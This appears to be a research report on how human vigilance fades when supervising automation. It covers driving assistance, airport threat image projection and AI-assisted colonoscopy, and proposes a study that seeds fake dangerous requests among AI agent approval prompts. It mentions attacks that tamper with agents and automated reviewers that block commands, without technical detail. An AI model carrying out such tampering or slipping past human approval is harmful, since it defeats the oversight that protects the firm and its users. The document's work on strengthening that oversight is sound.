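The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent volunteers cars for four weeks and filmed them driving. One car was a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers within the lane and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver must still watch the road and hold the wheel.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed 29 of these drivers on motorways and similar roads. They counted handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming and similar activities as distraction. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

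| Group | Total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist | Time distracted when driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

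Drivers who had the car before the second update were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. Getting used to the car can't explain all of this change, because their distraction in manual driving rose much less or fell.

The figures for these two groups come from very little driving. The ten people who drove before the updates used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour in the last two weeks. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or less than four minutes, compared with about half a minute in the first two weeks. In the researchers' model, the odds that these drivers were distracted while using Pilot Assist roughly tripled over the month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight fall to an elevenfold rise.

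Some widely reported figures from this trial need care. IIHS later corrected *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which described the first ten Volvo drivers, because of errors in coding the video. According to the correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In *Rinse and repeat*, the matching figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving during the last two weeks. The odds of driving hands-free with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold over the month.

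Drivers who had the car after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start, with no apparent change later. On average, each of them used Pilot Assist for two hours in the first two weeks. At that pace, they would have passed the earliest group's average for the whole month, about 16 minutes, within two days. So they may have become complacent before the first two weeks were over, which a comparison between fortnights would miss.

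Other explanations are also possible. The researchers had recruited this group for frequent motorway driving, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups' training had said more about its limits. Drivers may also have had good reason to trust the improved software more. Reagan and colleagues could test the first explanation by comparing drivers after equal hours of use. Studies of agent users must also choose whether to compare people after equal time or equal use, because one person may approve more actions in a day than another does in a month.

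### How drivers learned to satisfy attention reminders

Many partly automated cars remind drivers to pay attention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot used a steering wheel sensor to infer whether the driver was holding the wheel. If the sensor detected no turning force, the screen showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car sounded one tone and then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

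Drivers learned to avoid the later alert stages. Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that went beyond the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that ended at the first stage rose by 26%, from 262 to 331. Drivers took about as long as before to put a hand back on the wheel, but they let go about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. They also spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things around these first-stage reminders.

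The 26% rise understates how much behaviour changed. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80% of the reminders began, but the sensor had failed to detect it. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. If the shares also hold for reminders without usable video, reminders to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. Many of the early reminders were false alarms, which may have taught drivers to nudge the wheel as a formality.

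The threat of a lockout may have discouraged the longest lapses, since lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline is weak evidence about drivers in general. Mueller and colleagues also examined behaviour only around reminders, so they couldn't determine how attentive people were over a whole trip or whether their risk of crashing changed.

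IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that nudging the wheel counts as paying attention will nudge the wheel. Users of AI agents could likewise learn to click approval prompts without paying attention, because the software can only detect the click. Even users who have to type a folder's name before the agent deletes it may learn to copy the name without thinking about the folder.

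### Fake threats in airport X-ray images

Baggage screeners mostly judge X-ray images rather than a machine's decisions, but, like agent users, they look for a danger that almost never appears. Airports use a method called threat image projection to make such dangers seem more common.

Threat image projection software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library at a random position in the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether it inserted a fake. If it did, the fake disappears and she inspects the same bag again. If not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. A screener who doesn't respond in time sees a message saying that she missed a fake (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

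Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the system at a European airport inserted fake threat images into 2.9% of bags. Each of the two types of X-ray machine had its own library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Screeners usually changed position after about 20 minutes, which should also limit the vigilance decrement. European rules require extra training for any screener whose score falls below a threshold.

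A screener thus learns within moments whether she caught or missed each fake, while most simulated phishing programs give feedback only to people who fail. The second inspection also matters, because a real threat could be in the same bag and because it keeps screeners from assuming they are done once they find a fake.

### Whether fake threats keep detection high

The best direct evidence that detection lasts comes from Hofer and Schwaninger's study of 333 cabin baggage screeners. Over seven months, with a fake threat image in about one bag in 50, the screeners caught a very high and stable share of the fakes. But they had already practised with the same image library for several weeks, and most seem to have reached their best possible score before the study began. They may have remembered the images. The study also had no comparison group without fakes, so it can't show that inserting fakes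 kept performance high.

Hofer and Schwaninger also studied 74 screeners of checked baggage for 16 months with harder images. Scores from the first eight months correlated strongly with scores from the next eight (0.75). The better screeners tended to remain better, but this doesn't show that anyone stayed equally vigilant. If every screener's detection rate had fallen by 20 percentage points, the correlation would have been the same.

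Buser and colleagues used much more data, about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners over four years, to work out how many fakes it takes to measure one person's performance. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This worked only if screeners missed more than a tenth of the fakes on average, because scores are too similar to distinguish between screeners when nearly everyone does well.

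If a test with reliability r is made k times as long, the longer test has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), according to the Spearman–Brown formula. If 100 fakes give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give 0.82 and 400 give about 0.90. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. A screener at their airport would have to inspect nearly 14,000 bags to see 400 fakes. An agent user who approved 40 actions a day, with a seeded test in one of every 100, would take 250 working days to see even 100.

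In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. The screeners who did better on the fakes were also more likely to catch the real items. This makes the method a useful measure of performance, but it doesn't show that the fakes improve performance.

Some fakes are also easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a representative sample of the fake images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visual flaws, showed an unrealistic situation, or both. A screener who spots such a flaw gets credit for a detection, even though she might have missed a real gun.

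Another problem is that the score for cabin baggage counts only hits and misses. Among Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners, the rate of alarms on bags without a fake ranged from 0% to 19%. Some high scores may therefore reflect a readiness to raise the alarm. The checked-baggage system also inserted images of harmless bags, which let the researchers measure false alarms properly.

### Doctors who lose their AI assistance

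In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can point out suspicious spots. In a 2025 trial at several hospitals, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*) found that the software increased detection by 12.5%.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several Polish centres introduced it, to see how well doctors do without the software once they are used to it. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025) reports that the comparison covered more than 1,400 examinations by experienced professionals, and that the later ones took place several months after AI was introduced.

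Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for the decrease is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible.

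Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, and van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) published a reply in the same journal that December.

The fall may have causes other than AI. The patients were different people, and once the software was available, doctors may have used it more for some kinds of patient than for others. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain.

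Only a large difference between the patients could explain the whole fall in detection. In the study's model, patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma. If some unmeasured trait had an equally strong effect, doctors might find adenomas in 40% of patients with it and about 16% of those without it. The share of patients with the trait would then have to drop from 52% to 28% to lower overall detection from 28.4% to 22.4%. Smaller differences could still account for part of the fall, and so could a heavier workload. Following doctors over the same months at centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to rule out these explanations.

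Even if AI caused the fall, the study doesn't show whether doctors lost skill or just looked less carefully because they were used to software pointing things out. Withdrawing the software for a few weeks could help show which. Careless habits might disappear quickly once doctors know they are working without it, but lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild.

The study also tested doctors with the AI switched off, while agent users normally supervise a running agent. The findings are most relevant when automated protection stops working. For example, when Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual prompts, a user may have to judge commands herself after weeks without practice, just when the agent is trying to do things the automated reviewer considers dangerous.

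### How close these jobs are to supervising an agent

| Work | How often something goes wrong | How soon people find out | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly automated driving | Small steering lapses are fairly common and crashes are rare | Usually within seconds | None |
| Baggage screening | Real threats are extremely rare, but fakes appear in 1–4% of bags | At once for fakes, perhaps never for a missed real threat | Yes |
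| Colonoscopy with AI | Doctors find adenomas in roughly a quarter of patients, and the AI can miss some | Perhaps years later for a missed adenoma | None |
| Supervising an AI agent | Ordinary mistakes are common and attacks are probably rare | Often quickly for mistakes, perhaps never for a hidden attack | Yes, in attacks |

Driving is the most discouraging comparison. Before its first update, Pilot Assist often stopped steering at motorway exits, in tunnels and on curves. Drivers still became more distracted as they used it, despite these frequent reminders of its limits. An agent's everyday mistakes may similarly fail to keep its user alert, especially to attacks, which don't resemble ordinary mistakes such as a clumsy paragraph or a broken test.

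A doctor who misses an adenoma during a colonoscopy sees what looks like a healthy bowel and so, like an agent user who misses a threat, gets no feedback about the mistake. Fake threats give baggage screeners feedback that they don't get from ordinary work. This is the strongest reason to consider something similar for agent users, although no airport study described here shows how much fake threats improve detection.

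Of the three groups, only screeners face adversaries, as agent users do. Road hazards aren't timed to catch a driver who has relaxed, but a smuggler can choose an item that the X-ray image library lacks, and an attacker can buy the same agent and practise on it. Projected images can't reproduce deliberate choices like these because the software places them at random. Covert tests come closer because someone actually tries to get a prohibited item through.

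## Designing a study of agent users inside an organisation

A firm could measure vigilance decay by training some of its agent users and later showing every user, trained or not, a single fake dangerous request during ordinary work. The delay would vary between users, from one week to six months. At each delay, the gap between trained and untrained staff would show how much of the training's effect remains. Comparing untrained staff across delays would show whether caution also fades in people who were never trained. This study needs more care than simulated phishing because the fake request appears inside software that can act on real files.

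### What to measure

The main outcome should be whether the user refuses the fake request, since a refusal would protect the firm in a real attack. But refusals can mislead, because people also refuse actions they would rather carry out themselves, and a course may simply make them refuse anything unfamiliar. The researchers should therefore show each person a harmless request a few days after the dangerous one. It should look equally unusual, such as a request to copy data to the firm's own backup server. If trained staff refuse more of the dangerous requests than untrained staff do, but no more of the harmless ones, the course has taught them to tell the two apart.

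Some users will approve the request and stop the agent seconds later. By then a real attacker might already have the file, so the study should count these cases separately. Simulated phishing has a similar problem. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) tested staff at a German university hospital with 12 emails. Click rates were 9 to 23 percentage points higher than the share of people who went on to use the fake login page.

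A report to the security team is good evidence that someone recognised the danger, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that they missed it. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, only 29% of employees ever reported an email. Reporting also seems to be partly a personal habit. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A course that shows people where to find the report button could raise the reporting rate without making anyone better at noticing an attack.

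Time spent on a prompt is harder to interpret, because a long pause may mean that the person was reading carefully or was away from the screen. In the GitHub reviews that Yu and colleagues analysed, the delay before a review more than tripled while the number of comments fell. Software can exclude time when the prompt's window is inactive, but the remaining time also falls as people get quicker at reading familiar requests. Very short times are more useful. Nobody can read a 40-word command in half a second, so the share of long requests approved that fast is a minimum estimate of the share approved unread.

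The software can also record whether a user opens a request's details, much as HAT-Lab logged every action in its interface. But a user doesn't need to open the details if the first line makes the request clear, and may open them without understanding them. This measure works best when the summary looks harmless and the danger is visible only in the details.

A standing permission can let a dangerous action run without any prompt. If the study left out people with such permissions, staff would look more careful than they are. When a participant is due for a test, the software should check whether their permissions would have allowed the fake request and, if so, record that without showing it. Suppose 40 people in 100 have such a permission, and 12 of the other 60 refuse the request. The refusal rate is then 20% among those who see a prompt, but only 12% across all staff. The 12% figure is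 fairer for comparing groups, since training may change who creates standing permissions. The number of permissions is a less useful measure, because a narrow permission can be sensible and administrators set some of them.

Stated trust depends heavily on the task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 students to do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands and send messages. After the agent had emailed a professor, students rated their trust in it at 3.1 out of 5 and their wish to approve such actions beforehand at 4.65. They did not react this way when it checked which file to submit for a grade, although the stakes were higher. A single question about trust would hide this difference, so researchers should ask about particular actions. They should ask only after the test, because the questions could put people on guard. The same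 survey can include Li and colleagues' neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

### A fake request that can't do harm

The safest way to show users a fake request is to change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its experiment with hired testers. Suppose the agent asks to run a project's tests. The software holds that request back and instead displays a fake one to upload a customer folder to an unfamiliar address. It records the user's answer, discards the fake request either way, and then displays the real one. Approving the fake request therefore runs nothing, and the real action still needs the user's approval.

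The software must keep the fake request out of the agent's records, or the agent might try to carry it out. If a user then asked the agent about the request, it would deny making it, so the software should intercept the question, record that the user caught the fake, and cancel the request. Someone might also copy the displayed command and run it by hand. Any address in a fake request that looks external should therefore belong to the firm, and the firm's computers should block the exact commands shown.

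Volkamer, Sasse and Boehm, in *Analysing Simulated Phishing Campaigns for Staff*, warn that asking employees to switch off a protection creates a security risk even in a simulation, so fake requests shouldn't ask for this. People may also react strongly to a convincing fake. In the 15-month trial, the company cancelled a simulated email based on a fraud in which criminals pose as the chief executive, because it caused so much confusion. Someone on the security team should be on call to recognise a fake request within minutes and tell a worried user the truth, even if that spoils part of the study.

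This method doesn't suit attacks that corrupt an agent's advice. If the study gave staff a false ranking of real job applicants, someone could miss out on a job before anybody corrected the ranking. A practice task with invented applicants would be safe, but staff might recognise it as an exercise.

The fake requests should resemble the dangers staff would actually face. Organisations often have to adjust their filters to let simulated phishing through. According to Volkamer and colleagues, this can weaken protection against real phishing, and it makes it unclear whether the simulated emails would otherwise have reached anyone. Similarly, a command that an automated reviewer would block is a poor test of staff, who would not normally see it. The researchers should run candidate requests through the firm's reviewer and keep the ones it misses. However, Anthropic's testers refused only about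 5% of such commands, and a rate that low leaves almost no room to measure a decline. The researchers should therefore try the candidates on outside testers first and use those that a fair share of them catch.

Requests also have to be equally difficult at every delay, because poorer results on a harder request at six months would look like forgetting. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that even emails built around the same situation got between 18% and 40% of staff to use a fake login page, depending on their design and timing. Researchers can prepare about eight requests and use each one equally often in every group and at every delay, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

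The set should balance actions that send something outside the firm with actions that change files inside it, since the students who used OpenClaw were most wary of an irreversible action that other people would see. Developers and office staff will need different versions. At the German hospital, professions sometimes differed by more than 10 points in how likely their members were to fall for an email.

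The software should confirm that each request appeared on the screen and that a person answered it. Part of the data from the US health system trial was unusable because the email system quarantined nearly all the test emails for one control group in each of two months. Ho and colleagues also had to remove clicks made by Microsoft's automatic link checker. A script that approves prompts could distort a study of agent users in the same way.

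### One test per person, after a random delay

It is better to trace the decline by testing each person once, after a randomly assigned delay of 1, 4, 12 or 26 weeks, and withholding all results until the study ends. The four groups should be alike on average, so differences between them reflect the delay. If everyone took all four tests, each test could remind them of the danger, especially if they learned their results, and the fourth would measure the effect of three reminders as well as the course.

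The delays should cover both fast and slow forgetting. In their six-week trial, Lain and colleagues left at least two weeks between emails because earlier research had found that the effect of a phishing exercise lasts about 10 to 30 days. The one-week test falls before that period, the four-week test near its end, and the other two measure what remains after it. Twenty-six weeks is also about when Reinheimer and colleagues stopped finding a significant benefit from the German tutorial. They had planned to test every two months until the benefit was no longer significant. Fixing the delays in advance means that the end of testing doesn't depend on a chance result.

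The study needs to test untrained staff after the same four delays as trained staff. Suppose trained staff refuse 32% of dangerous requests after one week and 17% after 26 weeks, while untrained staff refuse 14% and 11%. The advantage from training has fallen from 18 percentage points to 6, a third of its original size. The refusal rate among trained staff has fallen by 15 points, but 3 of those points would probably have been lost even if the training had not faded, because the rate among untrained staff also fell by 3 points.

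A user who approves 40 actions a day would answer about 5,200 real requests in 26 weeks and see only one fake dangerous request. Showing just one keeps the test from training users, unlike the fakes that airports show baggage screeners in order to train them. The fake should appear among the first 20 prompts of the working day, so that tiredness late in a session isn't confused with changes over weeks.

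Withholding feedback means nothing unusual happens after either answer. People who report the request should get the same brief acknowledgement they would get for any other report. The 15-month trial suggests this is workable, because half of its participants never received confirmation when they correctly reported a phishing email.

### Separating the lesson from the reminder

Four groups can separate the effect of a lesson from that of the reminder that comes with it.

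| Group | What staff receive at the start |
|---|---|
| Full training | A fake request, a message saying that it was a test, and a lesson on how to spot tampering |
| Test only | The same fake request and message, but no lesson |
| Reminder only | A short message saying that attackers can tamper with agents |
| Untrained | Nothing |

If full training works better than the test alone, the lesson's content helps. If the test alone works better than the reminder, facing an attack helps. The difference between the reminder group and the untrained group shows the effect of a plain reminder. Unlike the warning email in the six-week trial, the reminder shouldn't threaten anyone or go to a manager.

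Everyone who gets the opening fake request should get the message afterwards, including people who refuse the request. If only those who failed got the message, the researchers would have to separate the effect of failing from people's lasting tendency to click, as Hydari and colleagues had to. The message should also say that no safeguard had stopped an attack.

The reminder group should get one message, on the day other groups start. If it got one every month, its members would always have had a recent reminder, while the course group's training would be up to six months old. Comparing a course with monthly reminders would be useful to an employer choosing between them, but it would need a fifth group.

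Half of the later tests should use the same kind of attack as the opening fake request, and half should use another kind. If staff who practised on a suspicious upload later catch suspicious uploads but not deletions, they have learned to recognise only one kind of attack.

### Individuals, teams or a staggered rollout

Assigning individuals to groups at random gives the most precise result for a given number of people, but untrained staff can learn from trained colleagues. Suppose a course raises detection by 20 percentage points, and a quarter of untrained staff pick up its main rule this way and benefit just as much. Detection in the untrained group then rises by 5 points, and the course appears to add only 15. This contamination probably grows over the months as more people hear about the course. The gap between the groups would then shrink even if trained staff forgot nothing, and researchers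 would mistake the spread of knowledge for forgetting.

Assigning whole teams to the same study group keeps most of these conversations within that group. It also makes the estimates less precise, because teammates tend to behave alike, and it doesn't stop people in different teams from talking to each other. The delay between training and testing should also be the same for a whole team. Otherwise, someone who refuses a strange upload in the first week might warn a colleague whose test is five months away. Testing all members of a team within the same two days, with different fake requests for different members, limits how much one person's warning can help the others.

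In a staggered rollout, every team takes the course, but some start later. This is often easier to justify to staff because nobody misses out. However, early teams can tell later ones what to expect, and the comparison group shrinks each time another team starts. Measuring the effect after 26 weeks would require some teams to wait more than half a year for the course.

Other changes at the firm can also distort the results of a staggered rollout. At a company described in *When Less Is More* (2026), 14.8% of employees had tried its new AI assistant by the end of March 2025. The company then made using it compulsory, and a month later the share was 46%. If a training course had started in April, a simple comparison of users before and after would have mixed the effect of the course with the effect of many reluctant beginners arriving.

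The best choice for most firms is to assign teams at random, leave one group untrained until the end, and train the rest in several batches. People tested at the same delay after training are then tested on different dates, so one software update or busy month can't affect all of them.

### Deception, monitoring and discipline

Staff can't know when a test will come, or they will watch for it. The six-week trial by Lain and colleagues is the best model for this. An ethics board waived informed consent after the researchers argued that they couldn't otherwise observe normal behaviour, that staff already knew they might get simulated phishing, and that failing carried no serious penalty. The company explained the experiment to participants afterwards and gave them 60 days to withdraw their data, which 14 did.

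Other large trials told participants less. The 15-month trial had no informed consent or debriefing, and at the US health system the only explanation was a lesson that some people saw after clicking a simulated phishing link. The researchers could defend this because both employers were already running these simulations for their own purposes and the researchers analysed only anonymised data. That defence is weaker for a study that introduces a new kind of deception.

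Weeks before the study begins, the firm can send staff a general notice that it sometimes runs security exercises in its software. The notice needs careful wording, because some phrases could make people check more than usual. For example, the instructions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, but also asked them to answer carefully and compared the task to supervising a new assistant.

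Some people will find the debriefing upsetting. Tolsdorf and colleagues surveyed 530 hospital staff who had used the fake login page, and 60% said the simulation had left them at least moderately scared. Of the respondents, 41% reported shame, 36% guilt and 25% hostility. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. An earlier simulation at another European hospital stopped after complaints from staff and their union. Volkamer and colleagues describe organisations that explain the results in staff meetings, where people can ask questions and object. This seems better than an email alone, as long as nobody mentions individual results.

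Withholding feedback also raises an ethical problem. Someone who approves a dangerous request in the first round of tests may not hear about it for nine months, and could approve a real one in the meantime. The firm should keep all its technical protections and its usual security course for everyone. An independent person should have the power to end the study early, for example if a real attack hits the firm's agents or if almost nobody catches the fake requests.

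Volkamer and colleagues conclude that many organisations would get better protection for less money from stronger filters, easier reporting and other ways of raising awareness. That is a good argument against making fake requests permanent before anyone has shown that they help, but a weaker one against running a single study that would help settle whether they do.

The law may restrict what the firm can record. Tolsdorf and colleagues note that labour and privacy rules in the EU often forbid tracking individuals in phishing simulations, while US researchers have more freedom. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a legal say over technology that can monitor their conduct. *Phishing Training Concept*, an online compliance guide, recommends a written agreement that limits the number of tests per year, sets out how the firm will aggregate and anonymise results, and rules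 out any link to performance reviews. The guide is no substitute for legal advice, but its terms are sensible in any country.

Testing each person once makes such an agreement easier, because the researchers don't need a history of anyone's behaviour. They need each person's group, delay, fake request and response, plus a random code for the team. Someone outside the firm can hold the list that links codes to names until the deadline for withdrawing data, then destroy it. Managers should never see results for a team, since they could guess who failed in a team of eight.

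Staff at the US health system were assured that their results would not affect their employment. A firm studying its agent users should put that promise in writing and extend it to people who refuse a genuine request because they suspect it is a test. Otherwise, employees who fear blame may approve fewer actions during the study than they normally would, or stop using the agent.

### A protocol for a firm with 2,000 agent users

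Suppose the 2,000 users work in 256 teams of about eight. Four groups and four delays make 16 combinations, so each combination gets 16 teams, or about 125 people. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the effect the firm wants to detect. The teams start in four batches of 64, three weeks apart, and each batch contains four teams from every combination. Researchers should randomly assign teams within departments, so that developers don't all end up in one group.

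| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | The works council, an ethics board and the data protection officer review the plan. Work on the software starts only after they agree. |
| 9 | All staff receive the general notice about security exercises. Engineers start building the display software. |
| 10–11 | Security staff try to make a fake request cause harm. Outside testers try the candidate requests, and the researchers choose eight. |
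| 12 | The researchers assign teams to groups and delays, and register their analysis plan. |
| 13, 16, 19, 22 | One batch starts in each of these weeks. Its teams receive the full training, the test only, the reminder or nothing. |
| 14, 17, 20, 23 | Teams with a one-week delay see their dangerous request. |
| 17, 20, 23, 26 | Teams with a four-week delay see theirs. |
| 25, 28, 31, 34 | Teams with a 12-week delay see theirs. |
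| 39, 42, 45, 48 | Teams with a 26-week delay see theirs. |
| 49–50 | The last teams receive the harmless request and the survey, which every other team has had in the week after its test. |
| 51 | The firm explains the study in staff meetings, offers everyone the lesson and lets people ask privately for their own result. |
| 51–59 | Staff have 60 days to withdraw their data. |
| 60 | The outside keyholder destroys the list of names, and the analysis begins. |

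All tests should take place on a Tuesday or Wednesday, since emails sent just before the weekend were more likely to succeed at the German hospital. Anyone who is on leave or doesn't use the agent on those days can take the test up to a week later. After that, the researchers should record the result as missing and report how many are missing in each group.

The notice in week 9 also acts as a reminder, which is why the first batch starts four weeks later. Every group gets the notice on the same day, so it can't create a difference between groups, but it could make people more careful in the early batches than in the late ones. The researchers can check for this by comparing untrained teams across the four batches.

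The firm should also keep the agent's approval settings unchanged until week 50 if the supplier allows it. A change like Claude Code's switch to auto mode would remove many of the prompts that the study depends on. If the firm can't prevent an update, it should record the date and continue, because each week's tests include teams from all four groups.

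## How many people such a study needs and how to read its results

The protocol for a firm with 2,000 agent users puts about 125 people in each combination of group and delay. That is enough to detect a large effect of training, but far too few to measure how quickly the effect fades.

### The formula for comparing two groups

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

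n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected catch rates without and with training. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which has a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose untrained users catch 13.6% of seeded tests, as Anthropic's hired testers did, and the firm wants to detect a rise to 20%.

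1. The z-values give (1.96 + 0.842)² = 7.85.
2. The two rates give 0.136 × 0.864 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.2775, which measures how much chance affects the results.
3. The squared difference is 0.064² = 0.0041.
4. The answer is 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0041, or about 530 people per group.

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 535 people. Both formulas divide by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

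More comparisons also require more people, because each one adds another chance of a false positive. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group to detect a five-point difference with 90% power, but 2,693 once they allowed for three comparisons. With the same allowance, the 530 here rises to about 710.

### Why fading takes 16 times as many people

Suppose half of the gain has disappeared by a later wave of tests, and the firm tests different people in each wave.

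| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wave | 13.6% | 20.0% | 6.4 points |
| Late wave | 13.6% | 16.8% | 3.2 points |

The study has to detect the difference between the two gains, which is 3.2 points. This difference depends on four measured rates, so the formula adds the chance variation in all four: 0.1175 + 0.1600 + 0.1175 + 0.1398 = 0.5348. The study therefore needs 7.85 × 0.5348 / 0.032², or about 4,100 people per group per wave. The total is 16,400 people, compared with about 1,060 for the first effect.

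Three things multiply the number of people needed. The loss is half as large as the original gain, which quadruples the number per group. Comparing four rates instead of two roughly doubles the chance variation, which doubles the number per group again. There are also twice as many groups, which doubles the total.

Statisticians call it an interaction when an effect depends on something else, such as the delay. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) derives the same factor for any interaction half as large as the main effect. He also shows that a study with 80% power to detect the main effect has only 10% power to detect such an interaction, and that when the study does find a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

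The number of people needed depends on how much of the effect disappears. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates that a study needs twice as many people per group if the effect vanishes completely, and four times as many if it falls by 70%. In this example, detecting a complete loss would take about 980 people per group per wave. A study therefore needs far fewer people to show that training has stopped working than to show that it works half as well.

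### Allowing for teams and dropouts

These figures assume that the firm assigns individuals at random. If it assigns whole teams, as the protocol does, it needs more people, because teammates tend to behave alike. The usual correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the team size and ρ measures how alike teammates are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical).

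With teams of 10 and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Detecting the first effect then takes about 770 people per group, and detecting the fading takes about 5,900 per group per wave, or nearly 24,000 in all.

The value of ρ is a guess, since nobody has published one for fake requests from agents. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training delivered to whole sites or programmes. For teams of 10, that would put the multiplier between 1.09 and 1.90. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care* describes a workplace trial whose planners used 0.037, based on a study of Italian public servants, which would give a multiplier of 1.33.

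Adding teams helps more than enlarging them. At ρ = 0.05, a team of 10 provides as much information as about seven unrelated people, and a department of 50 as much as about 14. Even a department of thousands provides no more than 20 unrelated people would. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* also warns that the simple multiplier can mislead when there are few clusters or the outcome is rare, and suggests calculating power by simulation. Researchers generate thousands of simulated datasets with a known effect, analyse each one as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

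Some people will leave the study or miss their test. Hickey and colleagues divide the required number of people by the share expected to remain, so an expected loss of 10% raises the number to recruit from 770 to about 860. This restores the sample size, but it can't correct for differences between the people who leave and those who stay.

### What 2,000 users can show

The protocol's teams have eight members, so the multiplier is 1.35 at ρ = 0.05. The 125 people in each combination therefore provide about as much information as 93 unrelated people. At any one delay, the study could reliably detect a rise from 13.6% to about 30%. With results averaged over all four delays, it could detect a rise to about 21%.

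The full protocol would probably miss even a large decline in the benefit of training. In the earlier illustration, the gain from training fell from 18 points after one week to 6 after 26 weeks, and the protocol has about a one-in-three chance of detecting that loss.

The firm would be much more likely to detect the same loss if it compared only the full-training and untrained groups, and tested them only at one week and 26 weeks. Each combination would then have 500 people, and the chance of detecting the loss would be about 86%. But the firm would no longer learn whether a reminder works as well as a lesson, or how caution changes between those two dates. If it wants to keep all four groups and all the delays, it should find other firms willing to run the same protocol and combine the results.

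### Testing the same people again

Testing each person in both waves halves the number of people needed. It also removes some of the variation caused by lasting differences between people, which reduces the number a little further. The gap that Hydari and colleagues found between staff who had clicked on the previous email and those who had not implies a correlation of about 0.11 between consecutive tests. If the correlation is similar for fake requests, measuring the half-lost gain would take about 3,650 people per group tested twice, rather than 8,200 tested once.

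Testing each person repeatedly also makes the average more precise. At a correlation of 0.11, eight tests of one person add about as much precision as 4.5 tests of separate people. This helps explain how Ho and colleagues could detect a difference of 1.7 points in a study planned around a difference of five.

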